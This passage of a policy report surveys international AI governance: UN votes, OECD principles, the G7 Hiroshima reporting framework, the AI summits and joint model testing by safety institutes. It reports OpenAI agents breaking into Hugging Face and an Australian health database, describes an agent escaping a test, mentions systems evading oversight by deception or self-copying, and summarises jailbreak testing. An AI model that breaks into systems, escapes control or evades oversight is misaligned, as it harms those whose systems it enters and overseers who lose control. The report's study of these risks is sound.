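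Chumakov dismissed such objections as tricks for postponing important decisions. He said some states had really opposed prioritizing help for developing countries and expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. Procedure is a convenient reason because it lets a government vote against a text on poor countries' needs without arguing against those needs. A government with purely procedural objections should be willing to support the same demands in the right forum, in New York next May. Some of the 57 would also have been reluctant to support almost any Russian text since the invasion of Ukraine, although none is reported to have cited the invasion as a reason.

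Zambia and Sweden had led the negotiations on the Compact, and Zambia abstained because it wanted poorer countries to be able to do more at the next Dialogue. Its example shows that it would be misleading to count abstentions as partial opposition to the UN.

The draft also lacked the support of many of the developing countries whose cause Russia had taken up. The G77 has more than 130 members, and even if every vote in favour had come from the group, over 50 of them would have withheld their support. The true number is higher because Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted in favour but are not members. The draft next goes to the full Assembly, which is due to consider it in December 2026.

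### Why the votes do not form a trend

Someone who lined up the results in order might conclude that support for the UN's work on AI was collapsing.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Create the panel and the Dialogue | Consensus | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | Committee text on information technology for development | 174 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
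| February 2026 | Appoint the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

The fall from 174 to 117 votes in favour mostly reflects absences, since only two states opposed the panel's members. The November 2025 text was also about information technology in general. The United Nations lists Argentina and the United States as its only opponents, and three absent states later said they had meant to vote for it. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel in February, according to the American newspaper The Republic, and many of them opposed the Russian draft nine months later. They could still support the panel and its 40 scientists while rejecting Russia's account of what those scientists and the Dialogue should lead to.

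Recorded votes have also become routine in the Second Committee. The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts in the press release that covered the Russian draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the committee voted on nine of the 12 drafts in the preceding batch, and that the United States opposed several. A vote on an AI text is therefore less significant than it would have been in 2024, when having no vote was normal.

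Following one government's votes on similar texts is a better way to detect change. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This was a real change of policy, but in only one country, where a new administration had taken office between the two votes.

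### American and Chinese views of the UN's role

In the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to the Assembly's president.

The American position has hardened over the same period. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the Assembly voted on the scientific panel in February 2026, the American delegate said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and would work with like-minded nations instead. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Kratsios warned the Council in September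 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

None of the Assembly's texts comes close to centralised control. The General Assembly cannot regulate a company, and a treaty would bind the United States only if it chose to join. The American argument is stronger as a warning about "drift", because principles that begin as recommendations can become the basis of other countries' laws, which American companies must obey when they do business there. This is a real disadvantage for the country with the most leading developers, but weakening the UN would not remove it, because other governments can also copy rules from the European Union or the OECD.

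The United States still takes part in UN meetings on AI, and it sent a speaker to Geneva. In the same month as Kratsios's warning, it also made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. But it objects to a universal body with authority, and its interests explain much of that objection. Its vote in the General Assembly counts the same as Tuvalu's, whereas in bilateral talks or a small group it can use its companies, chips and models as leverage.

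China has nearly the opposite incentives. It is outside the G7 and the OECD, but at the UN it makes joint statements with a bloc that includes most member states. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussing a new international AI institution within the UN, and it has called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance ever since. This policy has put little burden on China so far, because no Assembly text has required a Chinese developer to do anything. The initiative also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which China could later cite to refuse foreign inspectors. Its proposal for a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization suggests that it does not want to depend on the UN alone.

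Unlike the Assembly, the 15-member Security Council can impose legal obligations on every state when it finds a threat to international peace. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency, called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN panel had just described how AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

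France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Security Council's responsibilities. The argument is sound for those risks. The Council is the only UN body that could bind every developer's home government, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. These five include the two leading AI powers, while 178 member states have no vote on the Council.

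### The separation of civilian and military AI

The US-led resolution of March 2024, the Chinese-led resolution of July 2024, the scientific panel, the Dialogue and the Russian draft all exclude military uses. The exclusion made them easier to negotiate, because governments that would not discuss their weapons programmes in front of companies and campaigners could still discuss AI in schools and hospitals. It also keeps military questions with disarmament diplomats, who know the existing law on weapons.

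Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. For more than a decade, they have met in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Those talks require consensus, so one state can block a result. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the discussions spread to New York in 2025, the UN Secretary-General published his first report on military AI, and the Assembly agreed to informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. SIPRI adds that much of the talk remained exploratory. Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in Spain in 2026. The summits' declarations are voluntary, and China endorsed the one from The Hague but not the one from Seoul.

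States align differently on military AI than on civilian AI. In November 2025 South Korea presented a resolution on military AI to the First Committee (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States also opposed a second resolution, on the dangers of integrating AI into the command of nuclear weapons. A year later, in the Second Committee, the United States took the opposite side from Russia and North Korea, but again objected to what a UN text might lead to.

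The separation is based on how people use AI, but the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army disable them. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners asked the co-chairs after the Geneva meeting to include a ban on AI applications that use lethal force, a subject the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss.

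Loss of control fits neither set of meetings well. An agent that escapes from a company's test and breaks into a foreign government's computers is a civilian product that nobody has used as a weapon. Yet that government may at first be unable to tell the incident from an attack by another state. The Dialogue can discuss the product's safety but not a military response, while the talks on autonomous weapons concern systems that armed forces choose to deploy. The Security Council can consider both the accident and the response, but only 15 governments have a seat there at a time.

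## Principles and company reporting through the OECD and the G7

Any UN member state can propose changes to a General Assembly resolution before the vote. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy economies, and the G7 instead finish a text within a small group and then invite others to adopt it. The most widely copied definition of AI and the main international system of company reporting both began this way.

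### Writing the OECD principles

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee decided to form a group of experts to prepare principles for AI. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft, and ministers from the OECD countries adopted it on 22 May 2019. UNESCO's recommendation followed two and a half years later.

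The background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe its drafting as an "inclusive and participatory process". That phrase fits the range of professions involved better than the range of countries, because only OECD governments had to agree to the final text.

The text's five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe, and that the people who build or run it should be accountable for it. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. It is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that sign up ("adherents") to do their best to carry it out.

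Ministers revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had spread around the world. They added passages on misuse, false information and environmental sustainability, and wrote that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is the closest the principles come to addressing loss of control. But the shutdown provision applies only "as appropriate", and the principles include no way to check whether a developer could shut its system down.

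The committee that drafted the principles also reports on how well they work. In 2024 it concluded that they were a useful reference for national policy and that adherents were implementing them, though an outside assessment would be stronger evidence. The committee's next report is due by 2029.

### Who adopted the wording

In May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents to its AI Principles, including the European Union. The other 46 were the OECD's 38 members and eight non-member states. Only members can vote in the Council, which revises the principles.

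The principles spread further through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India, Russia and Indonesia, none of them OECD members. In June 2019, a month after the OECD vote, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China gave political support to wording it had no vote on. The G20 acted this quickly partly because welcoming a text commits a government to very little.

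The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more practical effect. The current version covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use nearly the same words, so a company that sells software in several countries can often decide just once whether a product counts as AI.

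Laws that copy an OECD definition do not change automatically when the OECD revises it. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", and the US Congress used the same phrase in a 2020 law that organised federal AI research. In November 2023 the OECD changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives", but this did not amend the American law. The difference could matter for loss of control, since a system that has adopted a goal nobody gave it fits the newer wording better.

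The definition is also broad enough to cover both a bank's credit-scoring program and a frontier model, so governments that share it may still disagree completely about which models are dangerous.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. By December the G7 had agreed on two voluntary texts. The guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and helping people to recognise AI-generated content.

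In March 2024, at a meeting in Trento, G7 ministers committed themselves to monitoring whether companies apply the code, and gave the work to the OECD. The OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe the original questionnaire. It had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
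- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it tells users that content comes from AI
- what safety research it does or pays for
- how it helps people and societies to benefit from AI

Companies could answer at any length and choose whether to write about one model or the whole organisation.

The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the OECD's rules, staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may ask it for further information, which is not published.

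The only consequence for a company that never reports is that its name and logo do not appear on the OECD's page of participants. A company that has reported can lose its place there if it lets more than a year pass without a new report, ignores a request for more information, or acts against what it reported. OECD staff do not check the answers, so a journalist, a customer or a former employee would probably have to discover such a contradiction first.

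### Who reports and who is missing

In late November 2026 the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, after a revised questionnaire came into use.

| Country of the organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

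Thirty of the 35 organisations that reported in 2026 are based in G7 countries. India and Romania, with one organisation each, are the only non-OECD countries on the 2026 list. No report in either year came from Africa, Latin America or China. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none to ten in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new questionnaire, so recruitment by the French government and French business groups probably explains much of the growth.

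The total is a poor measure of how much the reports cover, because a preparatory school in South Korea and the Paris public transport operator each count as much as OpenAI. Among the developers of the strongest public models, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in both years. Google apparently did too, though its name no longer appears in the list. Microsoft also reported twice.

Meta and xAI have never reported, although as American companies they are eligible. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had both promised to report, but by late November 2026 Amazon had not done so since 2025 and Mistral had not done so at all. When the OECD (2026) launched the new questionnaire in May, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a report on the list. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in the first year had not reported again.

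Chinese developers are absent for a different reason. A reporting organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Alibaba and DeepSeek apparently could not report. The reports therefore contain the least information about open-weight models, which Meta, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers have all released.

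### What the reports are worth

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two developers would often have found a general policy in one report and details of a specific product in the other.

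Most answers were too general for an outsider to check. Companies described teams that attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely reported how often the attacks succeeded. Many did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. These gaps were partly due to the questions, which often covered whether an organisation did something but not how. The developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail in their reports and linked to their own documents, which they can later edit.

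Bogen and colleagues recommend clearer guidance, some numerical answers, information about outside audits, and preference in government purchasing for companies that report well. All of these measures would leave reporting voluntary. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported in the first year, donate to the Brookings Institution, one of the two organisations behind the study, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties give little reason to doubt the study's criticisms, which are unwelcome to the donors, but more reason to examine its recommendations closely.

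The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a 2025 study of 20 of the same reports, was more favourable. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. But OECD staff had not verified the statements it summarised, so the study is evidence of what companies say they do. Writing the reports did help some companies find gaps in their procedures and decide who was responsible for what.

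The new questionnaire, version 2.0, covers AI agents and has different questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, judges it an improvement but finds that a company could still complete a report "without naming any of the AI risks it faces" or explaining how it reduces them. The study proposes that companies report against a fixed catalogue of safeguards and link each safeguard to a risk. An American standards agency already publishes a suitable catalogue with 72 entries. This would make reports easier to compare, and some companies may resist it for that reason. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports, companies they had interviewed objected.

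### The Friends Group and the Global Partnership

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024, five months after the G7 finished the principles and the code. The group began with 49 countries and regions and had 70 members by August 2026, including the European Union. It is open to governments that support what its founders call the spirit of the process. Members exchange information and help promote the code, but joining gives them no vote on its wording.

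Not all of them take an active part. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* records that 34 members, about half of the group at the time, came to Tokyo in March 2026. Cambodia, Laos and Indonesia were among the nine countries that sent someone of ministerial rank.

Membership of the Friends Group did not entitle a country's companies to fill in the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations in 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, were excluded because their governments met none of the three conditions, though three of the 13 are in the EU and may qualify through its adherence. None of the 35 reports from 2026 came from these 13 countries.

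The Global Partnership on AI grew out of an expert panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018. It began in 2020 with 15 founding members, including India, Singapore and the United States. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) concludes that the partnership struggled because it lacked a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept its name.

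The merged partnership had 44 member countries, according to the OECD (2024). Six, including India, Singapore and Senegal, were outside the OECD. All members take part "on an equal footing", including in overseeing the partnership's budget. Their companies may report under the Hiroshima framework, as India's Infosys has done. Existing members admit new countries by consensus.

This equality applies only to the partnership's own work. India can help decide what the partnership studies, but it has no vote when the OECD Council revises the AI principles. The OECD wants more developing countries to join, but it requires newcomers to commit to those principles first.

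### The 2026 summit in Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026) lists nine agreed statements. None was mainly about AI, though one concerned the safety of children online. The main passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities, and asked a group of financial cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". The statement, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported, places no duties on developers.

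On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined the leaders for lunch. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Access was urgent because the American order against Anthropic's two most advanced models, five days earlier, had cut off customers in the other G7 countries too.

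Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common standards and share information about security. One purpose was to keep frontier models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". Ministers were to complete the plan in September. On 22 September Canada's AI minister was still describing talks with his counterparts about a safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

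The digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. France then issued a chair's statement, which the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarised from the government's translation in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The statement is more specific than the leaders' paragraph. It mentions unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control and calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject, in digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The ministers considered a new high-level group to connect them as one option, but four months after Evian the G7 had created no new body.

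### Expert drafting or agenda-setting

Supporters of this approach consider it a sensible division of labour, in which a few well-staffed governments and their experts draft a text and others adopt it if they find it useful. Critics say it lets rich states capture the agenda.

Supporters' best example is the definition of an AI system. Writing it took technical knowledge that many ministries lack, and a government that copies it saves scarce staff time and gives up almost nothing. The OECD's members have also sometimes addressed the concerns of poorer countries. They added environmental sustainability to the principles in 2024, two years before the G77 complained that the UN's Global Dialogue had left environmental costs off its list of themes.

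The argument is weaker for the Hiroshima code and questionnaire, which involve political choices about what companies should have to explain and to whom. In a real division of labour, the adopters could send a draft back for changes, but the Friends Group did not exist until the code was finished. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers welcomed the group's growth among developing countries, though their declaration mentions no change to the code that any of those countries had requested.

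Expertise does not explain the eligibility rule, because the OECD could publish a report from a Nigerian or Chinese developer as easily as one from a Korean school. The OECD may want a cooperative government to turn to if a company misleads it, but this is a weak reason when OECD staff do not check the answers. Opening the questionnaire to every country would take little effort and might bring in information about models that the G7 otherwise knows about mainly from sources outside the companies that develop them.

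The October meeting also supports the critics, because France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the discussion of child safety but not to the one on AI security. The need for secrecy could justify a closed session on the weaknesses of particular models, but not one on what developers should do before a release.

However, "rich states" is too broad a description of who sets the agenda. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, observes that G7 members other than the United States regard their dependence on American AI as a liability, and at Evian they asked for access to it. The companies were in a stronger position. Analysts at the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, described them as taking part "almost on a level with national leaders". Meta and xAI can ignore the G7's questionnaire without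 consequences, so the governments that wrote it have gained little control over the developers it was meant for. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will then decide how much time the group spends on the code.

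## AI summits and joint testing of models

Unlike the G7, the AI summits have no fixed membership, so each host chooses the guests and the subject. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. Over that time, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and the declarations devoted a smaller share of their text to catastrophic risk. The first two summits led to a smaller network of government institutes that test AI models together.

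### Bletchley and the invitation to China

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. Eleven of the countries belong to the G77. Four of the declaration's ten paragraphs are mainly about frontier AI. In them, governments warned of deliberate misuse, of systems that people fail to control, and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing but did not specify tests or deadlines.

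Britain first suggested it would invite only "like-minded" governments to the AI safety summit, according to Air Street Press, an investment firm's blog. It then invited China. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers", as quoted by MR Online. Researchers had made a similar case at a workshop described in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*. Several thought the summit might be a brief opportunity to involve China, because the G7 and the OECD would probably exclude it, and it would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had begun drafting without it.

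Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. In a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she argued that the Chinese government sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also doubted that China would keep any agreement it made. Other British lawmakers objected to discussing sensitive technology with a military rival, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Air Street Press argued that democracies had not yet settled many of the issues among themselves and had little to gain from including a government with a record of subverting international institutions.

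Britain included China in only part of the summit. China signed the declaration on the first day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, lists ten countries, the EU and several AI companies, but not China. The Japan Times (2023) reported, citing China's ministry of science and technology, that vice minister Wu Zhaohui attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not listed him. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) credited Britain with persuading China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a commitment on testing before release. All four signed the general declaration, but none is listed in the more detailed testing statement.

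China's presence did not prevent a strong warning about catastrophic harm, which is some evidence that a larger group can agree on the nature of the danger, but much weaker evidence that it can agree on what to do. The declaration required so little that China could hardly have broken it, so it did not test Truss's doubt about compliance. Wu also called for making AI technology public on open-source terms, according to the South China Morning Post. Several Western governments worry about open-source release of the most capable models, which the declaration does not mention.

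The researchers' prediction that China would reject principles it had not helped write is also doubtful, since China supported the OECD's wording through the G20 in 2019. The argument about secrecy was stronger, but the closed session on testing already addressed it.

### Seoul and the companies' commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The ten countries and the EU that had issued the testing statement at Bletchley also issued the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then adopted their own statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

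The ministers were more specific about severe risks than governments had been at Bletchley. They named models that could help people without state backing make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to work on thresholds, levels of risk that a model should not exceed without adequate safeguards.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu AI and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached them. Each also promised not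 to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds the company had set.

When the companies signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. According to the International AI Safety Report, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The commitments probably helped to spread the practice, although companies had other reasons to write frameworks, such as new EU rules. Even if all twelve were signatories, eight of the 20 companies that signed did not publish or update a framework that year. No government punished a company for missing the deadline.

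The promise to hold back a dangerous model is also hard for outsiders to check. Each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and can rewrite the framework later.

### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries. About 60 governments, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

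RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the Paris summit made only a brief allusion to the aims of the Bletchley summit. It cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on a statement without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. France kept the environment in both the statement and its title. The United States refused to sign, and many observers thought this was partly because of the language on diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

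Britain had nearly the opposite complaint. It wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more attention to the harder questions of national security, so the two refusals were not a shared rejection of safety.

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States among the signatories, and Britain and China also signed. Vikaspedia later gave a total of 91 countries and international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. The declaration has seven pillars, which India called "chakras", but only one, on secure and trusted AI, is mainly about safety. Its preamble begins with sharing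 AI's benefits with all of humanity (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*).

| Summit | Signatories | United States, Britain and China | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three signed | Four of ten paragraphs mainly on frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China did not sign | Weapons and evasion of human oversight |
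| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Only China signed | A brief allusion to Bletchley's aims |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88, later 91 | All three signed | At most one of seven pillars |

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second Global Dialogue. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the priorities include using AI for prosperity and trustworthy and safe use of AI (BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Switzerland also wants to emphasise developing countries' participation (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026).

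### Whether wider attendance weakened the safety agenda

The table seems to support the claim that adding countries pushed safety off the agenda. A larger meeting includes more governments whose main concerns are electricity, jobs and access to AI, and a declaration can cover only a limited number of subjects. India's summit reflected those concerns.

But the best-documented pressure to remove mention of severe risks from a summit text came from the United States, which had signed the warning about them at Bletchley. A new US administration had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. If the Times report is correct, wider attendance cannot explain the US demand.

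The network of institutes is a useful comparison because it still has its original ten members. In December 2025 it removed "safety" from its name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presents this as part of a wider trend. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute just after the Paris summit, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. The network evidently did not need new members to change its emphasis. However, a name is a rough measure of emphasis, and Britain's institute continued to study dangerous models after it was renamed.

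Hosts also wanted investment. France announced plans for €109 billion of private spending on AI around its summit, and the New Delhi meeting produced a "$200 billion boost", according to the headline of Nolan's report. A host that is courting AI companies has a reason to talk about growth regardless of who attends. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* observes that each summit reflected the character of its host. The effect of attendance is hard to isolate because the host sets both the subject and the guest list.

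Vague wording may also be a cause of wide participation, because a vague declaration attracts more signatures. The United States signed in New Delhi a year after refusing to in Paris, and the number of signatories rose. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but American policy and the hosts' economic aims explain more of the change in the declarations than the number of countries does. Bletchley's warning was much stronger than the one in Paris, even though Bletchley had already included China and eleven G77 members.

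### The network of institutes

The governments that met in Seoul agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development".

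Nine of the network's ten members had also issued the testing statement at Bletchley. Germany and Italy had issued it too, but they take part in the network only through the EU. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America. India created an AI safety institute in 2025 but is not on the network's July 2026 list.

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the network's published work fairly well, since most of it is about how to measure models and very little is about which results should stop a release.

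The mission statement does not explain China's absence, or how any country could join. China had no national institute when the network began (a group of Chinese institutions formed one in February 2025), but this cannot be the whole reason, because the network also admitted government offices that were not institutes. Its membership comes from the group that Britain had assembled without China at Bletchley, and American policy now makes an invitation unlikely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American standards agency's aims in taking part.

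Secrecy is a poor reason to exclude China from the three joint exercises so far, because they relied mostly on public tests and the network published the results.

### The first joint test: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. One consists of school mathematics problems. Another tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The third covers 14 languages, and only the American institute ran it.

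The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores for the first two:

| Institute | Mathematics, correct answers | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

At first Singapore found nearly three times as many mathematical errors as the United States, even though both gave the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers. They found that the differences came from how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much room the model had to reason, not from the model behaving differently in Singapore. After Singapore corrected its test, its score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

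The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team spent more time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong. The British score is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American score is closer to what someone determined to get the most from the model could achieve.

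Suppose three governments agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 on a test of a dangerous ability, and each tested the same model. With gaps in scores like these, the United States would require the safeguards while Britain and Singapore would not. A common threshold is therefore of little use unless governments also share a testing method. No safeguards depended on the benchmarks the institutes actually used, which they acknowledged were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models.

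In the third test the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes concluded that native speakers could help design fairer tests, and they took this up in the next exercise.

### The second joint test: safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The network first published results in Paris in February 2025. The list of participants includes every member except the United States.

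The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing setups. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements.

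Human checkers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model scored higher. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the attempts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

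The AI judge was least reliable in Japanese and Telugu, where it disagreed with human checkers on 18.9% and 15% of answers, respectively. It often approved answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair, and the model explained how and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human checker did not.

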